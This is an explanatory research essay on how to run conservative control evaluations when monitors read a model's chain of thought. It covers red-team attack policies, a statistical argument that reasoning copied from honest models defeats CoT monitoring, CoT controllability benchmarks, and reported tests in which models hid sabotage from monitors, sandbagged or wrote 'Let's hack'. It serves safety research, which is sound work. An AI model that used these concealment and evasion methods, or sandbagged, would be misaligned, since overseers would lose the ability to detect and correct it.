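# Keeping control evaluations conservative when the monitor reads the model's reasoning

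## What a control evaluation measures and why visible reasoning complicates it

AI control is the area of AI safety research that studies how to get useful work from a model that might be working against its developers. The developers surround the model with safeguards, such as limits on what it can access, a second model that reviews its work, and people who investigate anything suspicious. Together these safeguards form a control protocol, and a control evaluation tests whether the protocol would stop a model that was trying to defeat it. Testers play the part of the hostile model rather than wait for a real one to do damage. They aim for a conservative estimate of the risk, one that errs on the high side and is ideally an upper bound.

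Researchers developed control evaluations for safeguards that judge what a model does, such as the code it submits. Developers now also read the reasoning a model writes while it works, and it is much less clear how to test that safeguard conservatively.

### Reasoning models and their monitors

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long reasoning before it acts or answers. The text it writes for itself, before and between its actions, is its chain-of-thought (CoT). Older chat models would write something similar if a user asked them to think step by step, but training pushed that text to look helpful and harmless, like everything else they wrote. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final result rather than the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that the reasoning may therefore contain things that training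 discourages in the answers, including an intention to misbehave. For example, models caught misbehaving have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

The same paper, which has about forty authors from the main AI companies and several research groups, gives two reasons why a model might reveal itself in this way. The first is necessity. A Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, passes information up a fixed stack of layers for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it produces. The only way to carry a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom is to write it down, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the CoT. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. Necessity is the firmer basis for a safeguard, because a hostile model might stop thinking out loud wherever it can manage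 without. Even necessity is not very firm, since it guarantees only that some useful text is on the page, not that a reader can understand it or that it includes the incriminating part. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, adds that reading the CoT will not catch harms that take no complex reasoning.

A monitor is a person or (usually) another model that reads an agent's trajectory, the record of what it read, wrote and did during a job, and flags suspected misbehaviour. A CoT-only monitor sees only the model's reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). An action-only monitor sees the actions and outputs, and a full-context monitor sees everything. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested monitorability, which is how well a monitor can infer things about a model's behaviour from what it is shown. It ran 13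 evaluations in 24 test environments, and in almost every setting monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states in its CoT that it intends to cheat, which makes it more monitorable than one that leaves this out.

Companies now rely heavily on monitors that read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated investigators that examine an agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of its activity. The company requires them for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model, and says they use roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Google DeepMind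 (2026) also monitors visible CoT, and tracks the share of traffic its monitors cover, their response time and their recall (the share of harmful trajectories they flag). In September 2026 The Stack, a technology news site, quoted Tomek Korbak, by then at OpenAI, saying that CoT monitoring "has no good substitute now". An evaluation that overstates how well such monitors work would therefore overstate the reliability of a safeguard in daily use.

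### How the test works

*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. Testers give an agent an ordinary main task in a safe test environment, along with a harmful side task that stands in for whatever the protocol is supposed to prevent. In one setting, the agent looks after an organisation's cloud accounts, and one side task is to switch off the rule that makes staff confirm their logins with a hardware device. The red team, the testers who play the hostile model, devises a procedure for completing the side task without the monitor flagging it. The monitor then reads the trajectories with the red team's instructions removed, and the testers count how many completed side tasks it fails to flag.

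That fraction is the miss rate, and recall is one minus the miss rate. Neither number means much alone, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall and is no use to anybody. Suppose a company's agents finish 10,000 honest jobs a day and its staff have time to look into 100 false alarms. The company can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 1%, and what it needs to know is how much harm the monitor misses when its threshold sits at that level. (Even this covers only part of a protocol. Griffin and colleagues borrow a longer list from METR, an independent evaluation group, which also asks whether anyone monitors the agent at all, whether the agent could break the monitoring system, and whether it could fool the human who follows up a flag.)

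Testers assume the model is hostile and don't try to find out whether it is. *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, from Redwood Research, which helped develop the method, lists the assumptions behind these tests. They assume that the model is always trying to subvert its safeguards, knows exactly which safeguards are in use, and knows a lot about the work it will get. They also assume that its copies can follow a common strategy, that it can attack as rarely as one time in ten thousand if that is the best rate, and that it can work out its strategy without leaving any legible trace. Redwood Research doesn't think all of these assumptions hold in most of the dangerous situations. But each is plausible, and a safeguard that works when they all hold will also work when some of them fail. The article compares this to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that a cipher should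 stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

Control evaluations don't assume that the model is arbitrarily good at carrying out its plan. Some catastrophic output nearly always exists, so nearly every protocol would fail if the tester could pick the model's output. The red team may study the kind of work the model will get, practise against the monitor and calculate how often to attack, but it may not see the particular inputs of the test. On those inputs, the model has to produce the harmful action itself. In its first control paper, which concerned hidden flaws in code, Redwood Research estimated risk as the proportion of the model's attempts that got past all the safeguards.

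When the monitor sees only the model's actions, a control evaluation errs toward overestimating the risk. An action that the red team brought about, such as deleting a backup, does the same damage and looks the same to the monitor as one the model chose for its own reasons. The model is capable of these actions, because it produced them. The red team also had weeks to plan and knew more about the monitor than the model is likely to know in deployment. If the red team's best efforts get past the monitor 5% of the time, the model on its own should do no better.

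A control evaluation's result depends heavily on what counts as the red team's "best efforts." *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the Griffin paper, reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the red team had produced them. A team that stopped early would have judged the monitor excellent. Griffin and colleagues point out that if testers make very hostile choices and find a high miss rate, people can dismiss it as unrealistic, but if they make milder choices, they can no longer claim that the test is conservative.

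The model may also fail to show what it can do. Getting it to perform as well as it can is called elicitation, and the worry specific to this field is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Redwood Research's remedy is to train the model on the task so that it can't hold back. But training can also teach the model something it couldn't do before, and then the test overstates its ability. This problem is manageable in an action-only test but much larger when reasoning is involved.

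### The argument that a control evaluation supports

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Aviation and nuclear power have long worked with such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats them as something to build towards, and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, takes over four kinds from earlier work by Clymer and colleagues. They are easiest to tell apart on a single risk, say that a model copies itself out of the company's servers:

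- An *inability* case argues that the model could not manage it in any plausible deployment.
- A *control* case argues that the safeguards would stop it if it tried.
- A *trustworthiness* case grants that it could succeed and offers evidence that it will reliably choose not to.
- A *deference* case relies on another AI system, one the developers have reason to trust, which judges that the model won't do it.

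Schulz puts the arguments in this order because each is harder to make than the one before. When he wrote in October 2025, developers had mostly relied on the inability argument, and he expected it to stop working as models improved.

A control evaluation supports a control case, so it assumes the model is hostile. Evidence that the model is well behaved belongs to a trustworthiness case and can't be used here. For example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* covers tests of whether models get around explicit refusals or mislead users about obstacles in their work. Those results are evidence about what a model tends to do, and a control case has to hold even if they are wrong.

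Reading the CoT can support either a trustworthiness case or a control case. Schulz suggests that a developer might search the reasoning for bad intentions during testing before release (trustworthiness), or flag them as they come up in use (control). He proposes combining a control case with an inability case for the model's no-CoT capability, meaning what it can do without writing any reasoning. Both ways of checking the CoT treat the absence of certain thoughts in the text as evidence that the model isn't having them, and in a control case that inference has to hold even if the model is trying to mislead the reader.

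Most measurements of monitorability don't test this. In one common type, OpenAI changes something in the model's surroundings and checks whether a monitor can tell from the CoT why the behaviour changed. A good score shows that the model reasons openly when nothing pushes it to hide its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues suggested that tests of monitors might need a red team, since most of the risk may come from an adversary trying not to be caught.

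### What the red team should write

When the monitor reads reasoning, each trajectory in the test includes both the model's actions and its reasoning. The red team has to supply both, and the argument that worked for actions doesn't apply to the reasoning. A harmful action does its damage whatever the motive, but the monitor reads the reasoning because it might reveal the motive.

The simplest way to get a hostile trajectory is to tell the model to carry out the side task. The model then tends to produce candid reasoning, which states openly what it is doing and why. Griffin and colleagues found that models under such instructions often write the words "side task" in their chain of thought. The monitor can't see the instructions, so the task looks unrequested, and the monitor flags it, often quoting the phrase in its verdict. A model with an aim of its own would have no such instruction to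 echo. High recall on these trajectories therefore mostly reflects the red team's prompt, and it makes the protocol look better than it is.

An evaluation could let the red team write any reasoning it likes. A person could put a page of innocent engineering notes before a harmful action, and the monitor might well pass it. But the model also uses its CoT to work through the task, so it may be unable to write that page and get the harmful task right at the same time. OpenAI's researchers call the relevant skill CoT controllability, meaning how often a model can shape its written reasoning as instructed while still doing the task. Letting the red team write anything assumes the model has this skill perfectly. That assumption errs in the safe direction, which is the formal case for allowing it, but the resulting estimate may carry very little information about the model being evaluated.

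Suppose a firm wants to know whether its auditor, who reads both the ledgers and the bookkeeper's working notes, would catch a bookkeeper who steals. It hires an actor to play the thief. If the actor writes "moving £500 to my own account" in his notes, the auditor catches him within a minute, and the firm doesn't learn whether the auditor would catch a thief who is careful about what he writes. If a novelist writes the notes instead, the auditor may miss the theft. But the real bookkeeper uses his notes to do his sums, and he may be unable to do them while keeping up a cover story as good as the novelist's.

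Visible reasoning complicates a control evaluation because it counts as both planning and acting, which Redwood Research treats differently. The red team may help the model plan as much as it likes, but the model must act on its own. Assuming that a model can plan without a legible trace does not affect the result when the monitor sees only actions, since it never reads the plan. When the monitor reads the chain of thought, the same assumption rules out in advance much of what the monitor was meant to catch. Without the assumption, evaluators have to show how well this particular model can hide a plan, and they risk overestimating its safety. OpenAI warned in March 2026 that evaluations could do this if models learn to reshape their reasoning when they know that someone is watching.

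A control evaluation needs adversarial reasoning, which is meant to keep a monitor from recognising a harmful aim, and it must be reasoning the model could really have written. Testers can look for it in three ways. They can instruct the model to keep its aim out of its CoT, which OpenAI calls an "adversarial evaluation" in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. For a control case, Schulz wants these instructions to include every kind of help a prompt can give, because a widely deployed model will probably come across published descriptions of the same tricks. Testers can also train the model by rewarding it when it completes the side task without the monitor flagging it. Or they can look for encoded reasoning, text that helps the model think but whose meaning a reader cannot recover, so the monitor can read the harmful plan without understanding it.

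## The theory of a red team that may write any reasoning

The most pessimistic assumption a control evaluation can make about reasoning is that the red team may write any text and present it to the monitor as the model's CoT. Under this assumption, a short statistical argument shows, without an experiment, that even a perfect monitor gains nothing from reading the CoT. The same argument shows what a developer would have to establish before claiming that reading the CoT helps the monitor.

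### The monitor as a statistical test

Write $a$ for everything an agent does in a job (its commands, its edits, its final output) and $r$ for everything it writes in its CoT. Honest agents don't all behave alike, so their behaviour is a joint distribution $H(r,a)$, the probability that an honest agent writes $r$ and does $a$. It has two factors:

$$H(r,a)=H(a)\,H(r\mid a)$$

$H(a)$ is how often honest agents take the actions $a$, and $H(r\mid a)$ is how often they write the reasoning $r$ when they take those actions. The hostile model has its own distribution, $Q(r,a)=Q(a)\,Q(r\mid a)$, and the red team chooses both factors.

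The monitor sees $r$ and $a$ and flags the trajectory with some probability $\varphi(r,a)$. Its false-alarm rate is the average of $\varphi$ over honest trajectories, and its recall is the average over hostile ones. The company fixes the false-alarm rate, say at 1%, and wants the highest recall at that rate.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933. By their lemma, the best test ranks trajectories by the likelihood ratio $Q(r,a)/H(r,a)$, which is how many times more often the hostile model produces a trajectory than an honest model does. The test flags trajectories from the top of the ranking down until it has used up the permitted false alarms, with a weighted coin toss for any exactly at the cut-off. Flagging a trajectory adds to both recall and false alarms, so the monitor should first flag those that add the most recall per false alarm.

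### Copying the reasoning of honest models

The likelihood ratio splits in the same way as the distributions:

$$\frac{Q(r,a)}{H(r,a)}=\frac{Q(a)}{H(a)}\times\frac{Q(r\mid a)}{H(r\mid a)}$$

The first fraction is the evidence in the actions, and the second is the evidence the reasoning adds. A red team that may write anything can set $Q(r\mid a)$ equal to $H(r\mid a)$ by picking the harmful action and then writing what an honest model taking that action would have written, with the same frequencies. The second fraction is then 1 for every trajectory, so the ratio depends on $a$ alone. The best full-context monitor therefore ranks trajectories exactly as the best action-only monitor does and has the same recall.

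The agent that looks after cloud accounts again does 10,000 honest jobs a day, with 100 false alarms permitted. In 200 of those jobs, an honest agent switches off the rule about login devices. Its reasoning cites a request from an administrator in 150 of them and a broken device in the other 50. A hostile model switches the rule off every time. To stay within 100 false alarms, an action-only monitor can flag only half of the jobs in which the agent switches the rule off, so it catches half of the attacks.

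If the hostile model writes that it wants a way back in later, which no honest agent ever writes, a full-context monitor catches every attack with no false alarms. Suppose instead that the red team has the model cite an administrator in three quarters of attacks and a broken device in the rest. The monitor could flag every broken-device job, which raises 50 false alarms and catches a quarter of the attacks. By also flagging a third of the administrator jobs, it would use the remaining 50 of its 100 allowed false alarms and catch another quarter. It then catches half the attacks, as before, and no other way of using the 100 false alarms catches more.

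The result doesn't depend on the monitor being ideal, or on its knowing what the red team will do. Take any full-context monitor, good or bad. For each action, work out how often it would flag that action, averaged over the reasoning that honest models write alongside it:

$$\bar\varphi(a)=\sum_r H(r\mid a)\,\varphi(r,a)$$

This defines an action-only monitor. It has the same false-alarm rate as the original and, against a red team that copies honest reasoning, the same recall. The red team can't lower the best monitor's recall further by writing other reasoning, because that monitor could ignore the reasoning and keep its action-only recall.

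Honest models never take some actions, which we hope include sending their own weights to an outside server. For these actions, $H(a)$ is zero and the red team has no honest reasoning to copy. The monitor doesn't need the reasoning, because it can flag these actions every time without raising false alarms. Reasoning could only help it judge actions that honest models sometimes take, for a good reason or by mistake, such as changing a permission or leaving a security hole in code. In those cases, an attack differs from ordinary work mainly in its motive, which the copied reasoning hides.

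(An actual monitor might still fail to recognise a never-taken action in the middle of a long script, and an explanation of the script could help it. The theory has no room for this, since the ideal monitor already understands everything it sees.)

### What any credit for the reasoning rests on

An unrestricted red team therefore gives CoT monitoring no credit. In the ideal case, the estimate doesn't depend on the model under test, because the red team writes the reasoning. A model that cannot conceal anything would get the same estimate as one that conceals perfectly.

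A developer who wants credit for reading the CoT has to claim that there are pairs $(r,a)$ which a person could type out but the model cannot produce. The size of the claim is easy to state. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between $Q(r\mid a)$ and $H(r\mid a)$, averaged over the attacks. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of texts, so it is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 if the two never overlap. Replacing honest reasoning with the hostile model's own reasoning changes the chance of a flag by at most $d$, so

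$$\text{recall with reasoning}\;\le\;\text{best recall on actions alone}+d$$

If a company says that reading the CoT adds 25 points of recall in the worst case, it must also accept that the model cannot bring $d$ below 0.25, even when it tries as hard as it can.

The obvious support for such a claim is that the model needs its CoT to do the harmful task. That isn't quite enough. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, show why with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. They assume that whether an output is harmful depends only on the prompt and the output itself. Write $I_{\text{output}}$ for what the CoT reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals, and $I_{\text{harm}}$ for what it reveals, again beyond the prompt, about whether the output is harmful.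 The first quantity splits into two parts:

$$I_{\text{output}}=I_{\text{harm}}+I_{\text{rest}}$$

If the task is impossible without the CoT, the left side must be positive. But all of it may be $I_{\text{rest}}$, information about the output that is irrelevant to whether the output is harmful.

In the login example, the agent may need its CoT to find the right setting among several hundred, but an honest agent with the same job would write out the same search, so the necessary text is also innocent. The developer has to show that the harmful plan needs thoughts that honest models taking the same actions don't write down. That seems more plausible for a long plan, in which the model has to work out how several small changes combine, than for a single step. *Monitoring Monitorability* offers some support by reporting that longer CoTs are typically easier to monitor, although a long CoT from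 a model with nothing to hide differs from one written by a model maintaining a cover story.

Claims of this kind also go out of date, so a developer who established last year that a model couldn't produce certain pairs would have to establish it again for this year's model. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9% of OpenAI's tests at one length of CoT, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Training may also change what a model writes without anyone intending it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that rewarding results can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward never evaluates the reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models before release and reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many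 of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Monitors that do worse with more to read

An ideal monitor never loses by seeing more. Anwar and colleagues prove a version of this for a monitor that reads the prompt and the CoT, compared with one that reads only the prompt. The gain in accuracy $\delta$ satisfies

$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I_{\text{harm}}}$$

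The zero on the left holds only for the ideal monitor. An actual monitor is a language model with instructions, and misleading reasoning can fool it. The paper bounds its shortfall from the ideal by the sum of two errors. The *information gap* is the monitor's failure to work out from the CoT what the agent is going to do. The *elicitation error* is its failure to judge correctly whether a behaviour it has identified is harmful. The paper expects elicitation error to be the larger of the two with current models, and gives the example of monitors distracted by misleading rationalisations.

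A recent result suggests that the damage can be large. The UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra monitor records of GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when given the record of actions, and 51% when also given the full chain of thought. According to Exame, the card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop in detection. The article doesn't give false-alarm rates either, so some of the drop could come from the monitor flagging less overall. That would be a different fault, and a new threshold might partly fix it.

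Anwar and colleagues show that a model monitoring itself has no information gap, since it predicts its own behaviour perfectly. The monitor here, GPT-6.2 Astra, is closely related to GPT-6 Astra, so it should probably follow that model's reasoning fairly well. If so, the extra misses look more like elicitation error, meaning that the monitor understood the explanation and accepted it. The institute raised the possibility that models from one family share blind spots. It had little choice of monitor, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models.

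People have the same weakness. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis, by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, of the account an agent sends with its code for human review. Even good reviewers tend to go along with the intent stated in it. Such an account isn't a CoT, since the agent writes it for the reviewer, but a hostile model's CoT might well have the same effect.

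So the recall of an action-only monitor is not a lower bound on the recall of an actual full-context monitor. A developer can restore that lower bound by running an action-only monitor separately and investigating whatever either monitor flags. Misleading reasoning can't reduce what the action-only monitor catches, because that monitor never sees it. However, the second monitor adds false alarms. To keep the overall false alarm rate within 1%, the developer might have to limit each monitor to 0.5%, and each would catch less at that setting.

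### Reasoning written after the action

The derivation lets the red team choose the action first and then write reasoning to fit it. A reasoning model writes the CoT first, and the action follows from the prompt and the CoT together. As Anwar and colleagues point out in a different context, the output is not yet fully determined while the model is writing. The difference grows in a long job, because the model writes its reasoning before each command without knowing what the command will return, while a person who edits the reasoning afterwards knows how everything turned out.

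A model could match that person's work in two ways. It could choose the action without writing anything, which leaves the CoT free for a cover story, or it could do its real reasoning in text that also passes for honest reasoning. Schulz relies on a related distinction from Emmons and colleagues, between a CoT that the model needs to reach its result and a CoT that only rationalises a result it could have reached anyway. Nobody can trust a rationalising CoT to be accurate. When the model needs the CoT, Schulz writes, current models report their steps faithfully, though he warns that future models may not.

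Reasoning composed after the fact is probably close to what the model could do when the action is easy, but it may considerably overstate the model's ability when the action is difficult. The estimate still errs in the safe direction, but a developer who relied on it might abandon a monitor that would have worked, or spend limited staff time on the wrong safeguard.

### Lower and upper bounds

Let $m^*$ be the highest miss rate that this model could achieve against this monitor with any attack. A conservative estimate has to be at least as high as $m^*$. Testers try a finite number of attacks and report the highest miss rate they find, $m_{\text{tried}}$. If the model produced those attacks itself, $m_{\text{tried}}$ is a lower bound on $m^*$, but a safety case needs an upper bound. The miss rate of Griffin and colleagues' monitor varied widely with the way the red team produced its attacks,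 which shows how far below $m^*$ a lower bound can be.

Letting the red team write any reasoning enlarges the set of permitted attacks. Call the highest miss rate in this larger set $M$. Then

$$m_{\text{tried}}\le m^*\le M$$

and $M$ is the upper bound that a conservative evaluation wants. The trouble is that no experiment measures $M$. A red team with complete freedom still tries only so many attacks, and the highest miss rate it finds is a lower bound on $M$, which may fall on either side of $m^*$. If a firm hires a mediocre novelist to write a thieving bookkeeper's notes, the real bookkeeper may turn out to be better at it. Freedom to write anything makes an estimate conservative only if the red team makes good use of the freedom.

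For an ideal monitor, the derivation shows that $M$ is the worst miss rate on actions alone, so no experiment on reasoning is needed. Someone still has to estimate that rate by trying attacks. This estimate is more reliable than one that involves reasoning, because the red team can't invent actions that the model is unable to carry out. But it still depends on the judgement that the red team searched well enough, which no theorem proves.

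### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A company wants to know whether a hostile model could complete a plan with three harmful steps. Its monitor reviews each step separately at a fixed false-alarm rate, and the plan succeeds only if all three steps go unflagged. The company measures recall in three ways: with a monitor that sees only actions, with reasoning from a model instructed to conceal its aim, and with candid reasoning.

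| What the monitor reads | Recall on each step | Chance that all three steps go unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Actions alone | 60% | 6.4% |
| Actions, and reasoning from a model told to conceal its aim | 85% | 0.34% |
| Actions and candid reasoning | 98% | 0.0008% |

The last column is the cube of the miss rate, for example 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. In a million attempts, the plan would succeed about 64,000 times by the first estimate, 3,400 times by the second and 8 times by the third. The miss rates for a single step differ by a factor of at most 20, but over three steps that factor becomes 8,000. The order of the first and last rows matches what OpenAI found in its monitorability tests, but the size of the differences is not evidence of anything.

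The company can't use the bottom row in a control case, because that row assumes a hostile model that announces what it is doing. It can use the top row without making any claim about what the model can write. To use the middle row, it has to argue that its instructions brought out the best concealment the model is capable of. If that is wrong and a better prompt would have reduced recall from 85% to 70%, the chance of three misses would be 2.7%, eight times the figure in the table.

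Even the figure in the top row could be too low. If the company deploys a full-context monitor, and well-written reasoning reduces that monitor's recall to 50%, the plan succeeds 12.5% of the time.

The multiplication also assumes that the three misses are independent, which favors the company. A monitor that misses the problem with the first step may miss the problems with the next two for the same reason, and a hostile model would look for a plan where this is likely. In the extreme case, where the monitor misses either all three steps or none, the plan's chances of success are 40%, 15% and 2%.

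### How much help the model should get

Most developers will want to defend the middle row, and its weak point is the word "best". A model that fails to conceal its aim after one line of instruction might succeed after a page. Schulz asks how much help a test must give a model before testers can conclude that it cannot evade the monitor. He starts from experiments by Emmons and colleagues, who gave models progressively more help, from information about the monitoring up to training against the monitor. Models evaded the monitor better as the help increased, and with enough training they evaded it completely.

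If every resource counts, including unlimited training, the model fails and the company is back in the top row, so the answer has to limit which resources count. Training is the hard case for Schulz because it can give a model an ability it didn't have. The answer depends on how much training the evasion takes compared with the pressure the model met in its ordinary training, and he regards a rigorous comparison of the two as an open problem. Failure also counts as inability only if the model was trying. A model could sandbag through every stage that relies on prompts, and could even hold back during the training stage by never producing the behaviour that the training is meant to reward.

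He holds that a control test must include every kind of help a prompt can give. If even one prompt succeeds, the developer must assume that the model can evade the monitor, and the safety case fails. He is less strict about a trustworthiness case, where the monitor only has to work during testing. There the developer can keep descriptions of evasion methods away from the model, or make sure that the monitor has read them too.

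## Experiments that instruct a model to control its reasoning

The simplest way for a tester to help a model hide a harmful aim is to tell it to, but the model may refuse, and if it complies, somebody has to judge how well it hid the aim. In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers at three universities released CoT-Control, a benchmark that avoids both difficulties by asking for something harmless. The model gets an ordinary problem and a rule for its reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word or writing only in lower case. The idea is that a model that can't keep one word out of its CoT will probably struggle to keep a plan out of it.

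### CoT-Control's scores

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from one of five older benchmarks with one rule that the model's reasoning must follow. The benchmarks cover exam questions, using software tools and repairing code. A model's controllability score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the rule. OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and reported scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models.

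Other reports give a higher maximum. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* has the same minimum, which it attributes to DeepSeek R1, but a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, lists that model among the 13, so both figures probably come from the same experiment. OpenAI's summary most likely gives a lower maximum because it refers to "current" models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a year old by then and Anthropic had already replaced it. A worst-case argument should use the higher figure, because a model's age is no reason to leave it out if the question is how well reasoning models can control their CoT and that model did it best. Most of the models stayed below 10%.

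The low scores don't come from misunderstanding the rules. According to The Decoder, the same models scored between 37.8% and 69.3% when the rules applied to their final output. Models also often noticed that they were failing. GPT-5.2, told to avoid one word, used it several times, remarked on the slip in its CoT, and then used it four more times.

OpenAI tried two ways of raising the scores. Telling models that someone was monitoring or evaluating their reasoning helped a little, by up to four percentage points according to The Decoder. An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the rules used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of rule, such as leaving out the spaces between words. This is weak evidence that no easy general prompt lets models control their reasoning, because it comes from a single search method, and a person or a stronger model might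 search better.

OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to CoT monitoring at that time. It also called the tasks a proxy for the test it would have liked to run, which would check whether models that pursue bad aims of their own accord can keep those aims out of their reasoning. It began to publish the score for each new frontier model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which controlled 0.3% of CoTs that were 10,000 characters long.

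### Failures at the first word

A model could score low because it can't shape its reasoning, or because a habit gets in the way of the test. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found that habit plays a considerable part. They gave open-weight models eight rules of the same sort and looked at where the reasoning first broke them. For four rules that can be checked token by token, such as writing in capitals or numbering each sentence, about 98% of the failed responses broke the rule at the first token.

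This is because these models nearly always begin the same way. Qwen3-32B starts with the word "Okay" with a probability of 99.89% when given no rule and 99.40% when given one. The instruction makes compliant openings more probable, but they were so improbable to begin with that the model still almost never picks one. A model told to write in capitals therefore almost always breaks the rule with its first word, before it has reasoned about anything.

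Van Deventer and colleagues then changed how the models' reasoning began and added worked examples to the prompt. Average compliance rose from 8% to 49% for Qwen3-32B and from 3% to 37% for OLMo-3.1-32B. These averages include partial credit, so they can't be compared directly with CoT-Control's scores. Nobody would adjust the opening of a hostile model's reasoning in deployment, so the higher figures don't measure what it would do there, but they do show that much of the apparent inability was shallow. A model that wants to mislead a monitor can also start with "Okay" as usual and begin its cover story in the second sentence, so the paper argues that current benchmarks may understate the control a model could exercise later in its reasoning.

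The criticism is weaker for the rules that most resemble concealment. The eight rules fall into three groups: adding something to the reasoning, changing its style, and suppressing something, such as a given word. Changing the opening helped mainly with the addition and style rules. Scores on the rule to omit a word changed comparatively little, so a low score on it may reflect a real limit on the model's ability.

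Suppression also seems to be a partly separate skill. Across twelve models, scores on the addition and style rules correlated with each other (0.61 on average), as did scores on the two suppression rules (0.74), but the average correlation between the two groups was −0.29. An overall controllability score combines both groups, so it could rise because a model has become better at writing in Spanish on request.

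Van Deventer and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether models that can control their reasoning are harder to monitor. In a test where the monitor had to work out which physics theorems a model had used, models that were better at suppression were harder to monitor (correlations of −0.55 and −0.37), while models that were better at addition and style were easier to monitor (0.29 to 0.74). Other tests showed weak correlations or none, and one showed positive correlations for every rule. These results are weak evidence about other models, because the sample had only twelve models and nearly all of them scored close to the top or the bottom on several tests. They do support the paper's recommendation to report suppression separately.

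There were other signs that the March scores were too low. Van Deventer and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of fine-tuning raised controllability. They also cite a September 2026 article by Arun Jose on Redwood Research's blog, which describes such evaluations as "very under-elicited" in its title. One of the models they tested, GLM-5.2, complied about half the time when given only the instruction.

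### GPT-6 Astra's controllability

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports controllability by length of CoT, because a long CoT is harder to control than a short one. For CoTs of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, controllability was 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The increase appeared in all three sets of exam questions that OpenAI used and across all eight types of rule, so a single easy rule can't account for it. Unusual openings alone can't explain it either, because the eight types include suppression.

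The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own test before release, in which Astra kept to the constraint in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. Both AISI's test and OpenAI's show a large jump between the two models, but the success rates differ greatly between the tests. Sol succeeded only about one time in six on OpenAI's test, and AISI's result shows that this figure was not an upper limit on Sol's ability to control its reasoning. The tests differ in their constraints and perhaps in the length of the reasoning, so neither figure measures Sol's controllability in general.

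AISI also found that control weakens considerably over longer reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that, in AISI's later results, recent models in general are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words.

How reassuring this is depends on why control weakens. If a model's only failures are random slips at a constant rate, a compliance rate of 60.9% at 1,000 tokens implies a rate of 0.609¹⁰, or 0.7%, at 10,000 tokens. A hostile model with a long plan would then almost certainly give itself away. But if many failures happen at the start, as they did in the open-weight models, a model that gets past the start may go on complying for a long time, and the decline would be much slower. A hostile model also needs to control its reasoning only at the points where its aim would show,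 and those may be few.

In interpreting its score, AISI said that Astra has capabilities that could enable it to evade monitoring. It added that it had not directly tested whether Astra does so and that its testing time had been limited.

### What the monitors caught

In one experiment, OpenAI tested evasion directly by telling Astra to attack a decoy storage system and counting how many of the successful attacks a monitor flagged. It instructed Astra to attack because Astra seldom did so unasked. OpenAI said nothing about monitoring in one condition, told Astra that a CoT-only monitor was in place in another, and instructed Astra to evade the monitor in a third.

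When OpenAI didn't tell Astra about the CoT-only monitor, the monitor caught every attack. Recall was substantially lower when Astra knew about the monitor, and lower still when it was instructed to evade it. The drop from knowledge alone is surprising, since nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A control case can't use the 100% result, because control tests assume that the model knows which safeguards are in use, so testers should at least tell the model about the monitor. A full-context monitor had 100% recall, which OpenAI attributes to how incriminating the actions were.

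A second experiment is closer to the usual design of a control evaluation. OpenAI rebuilt its own employees' partly finished coding sessions in an isolated environment, gave the model a sabotage side task, and told it to hide the task from the monitors. Astra was much better than Sol at evading CoT-only monitors, particularly when it had step-by-step guidance for the side task and when it was set to reason less. Evasion was close to zero against a full-context monitor that OpenAI had tuned to miss as little as possible, though the system card describes one successful evasion of a specialised full-context monitor.

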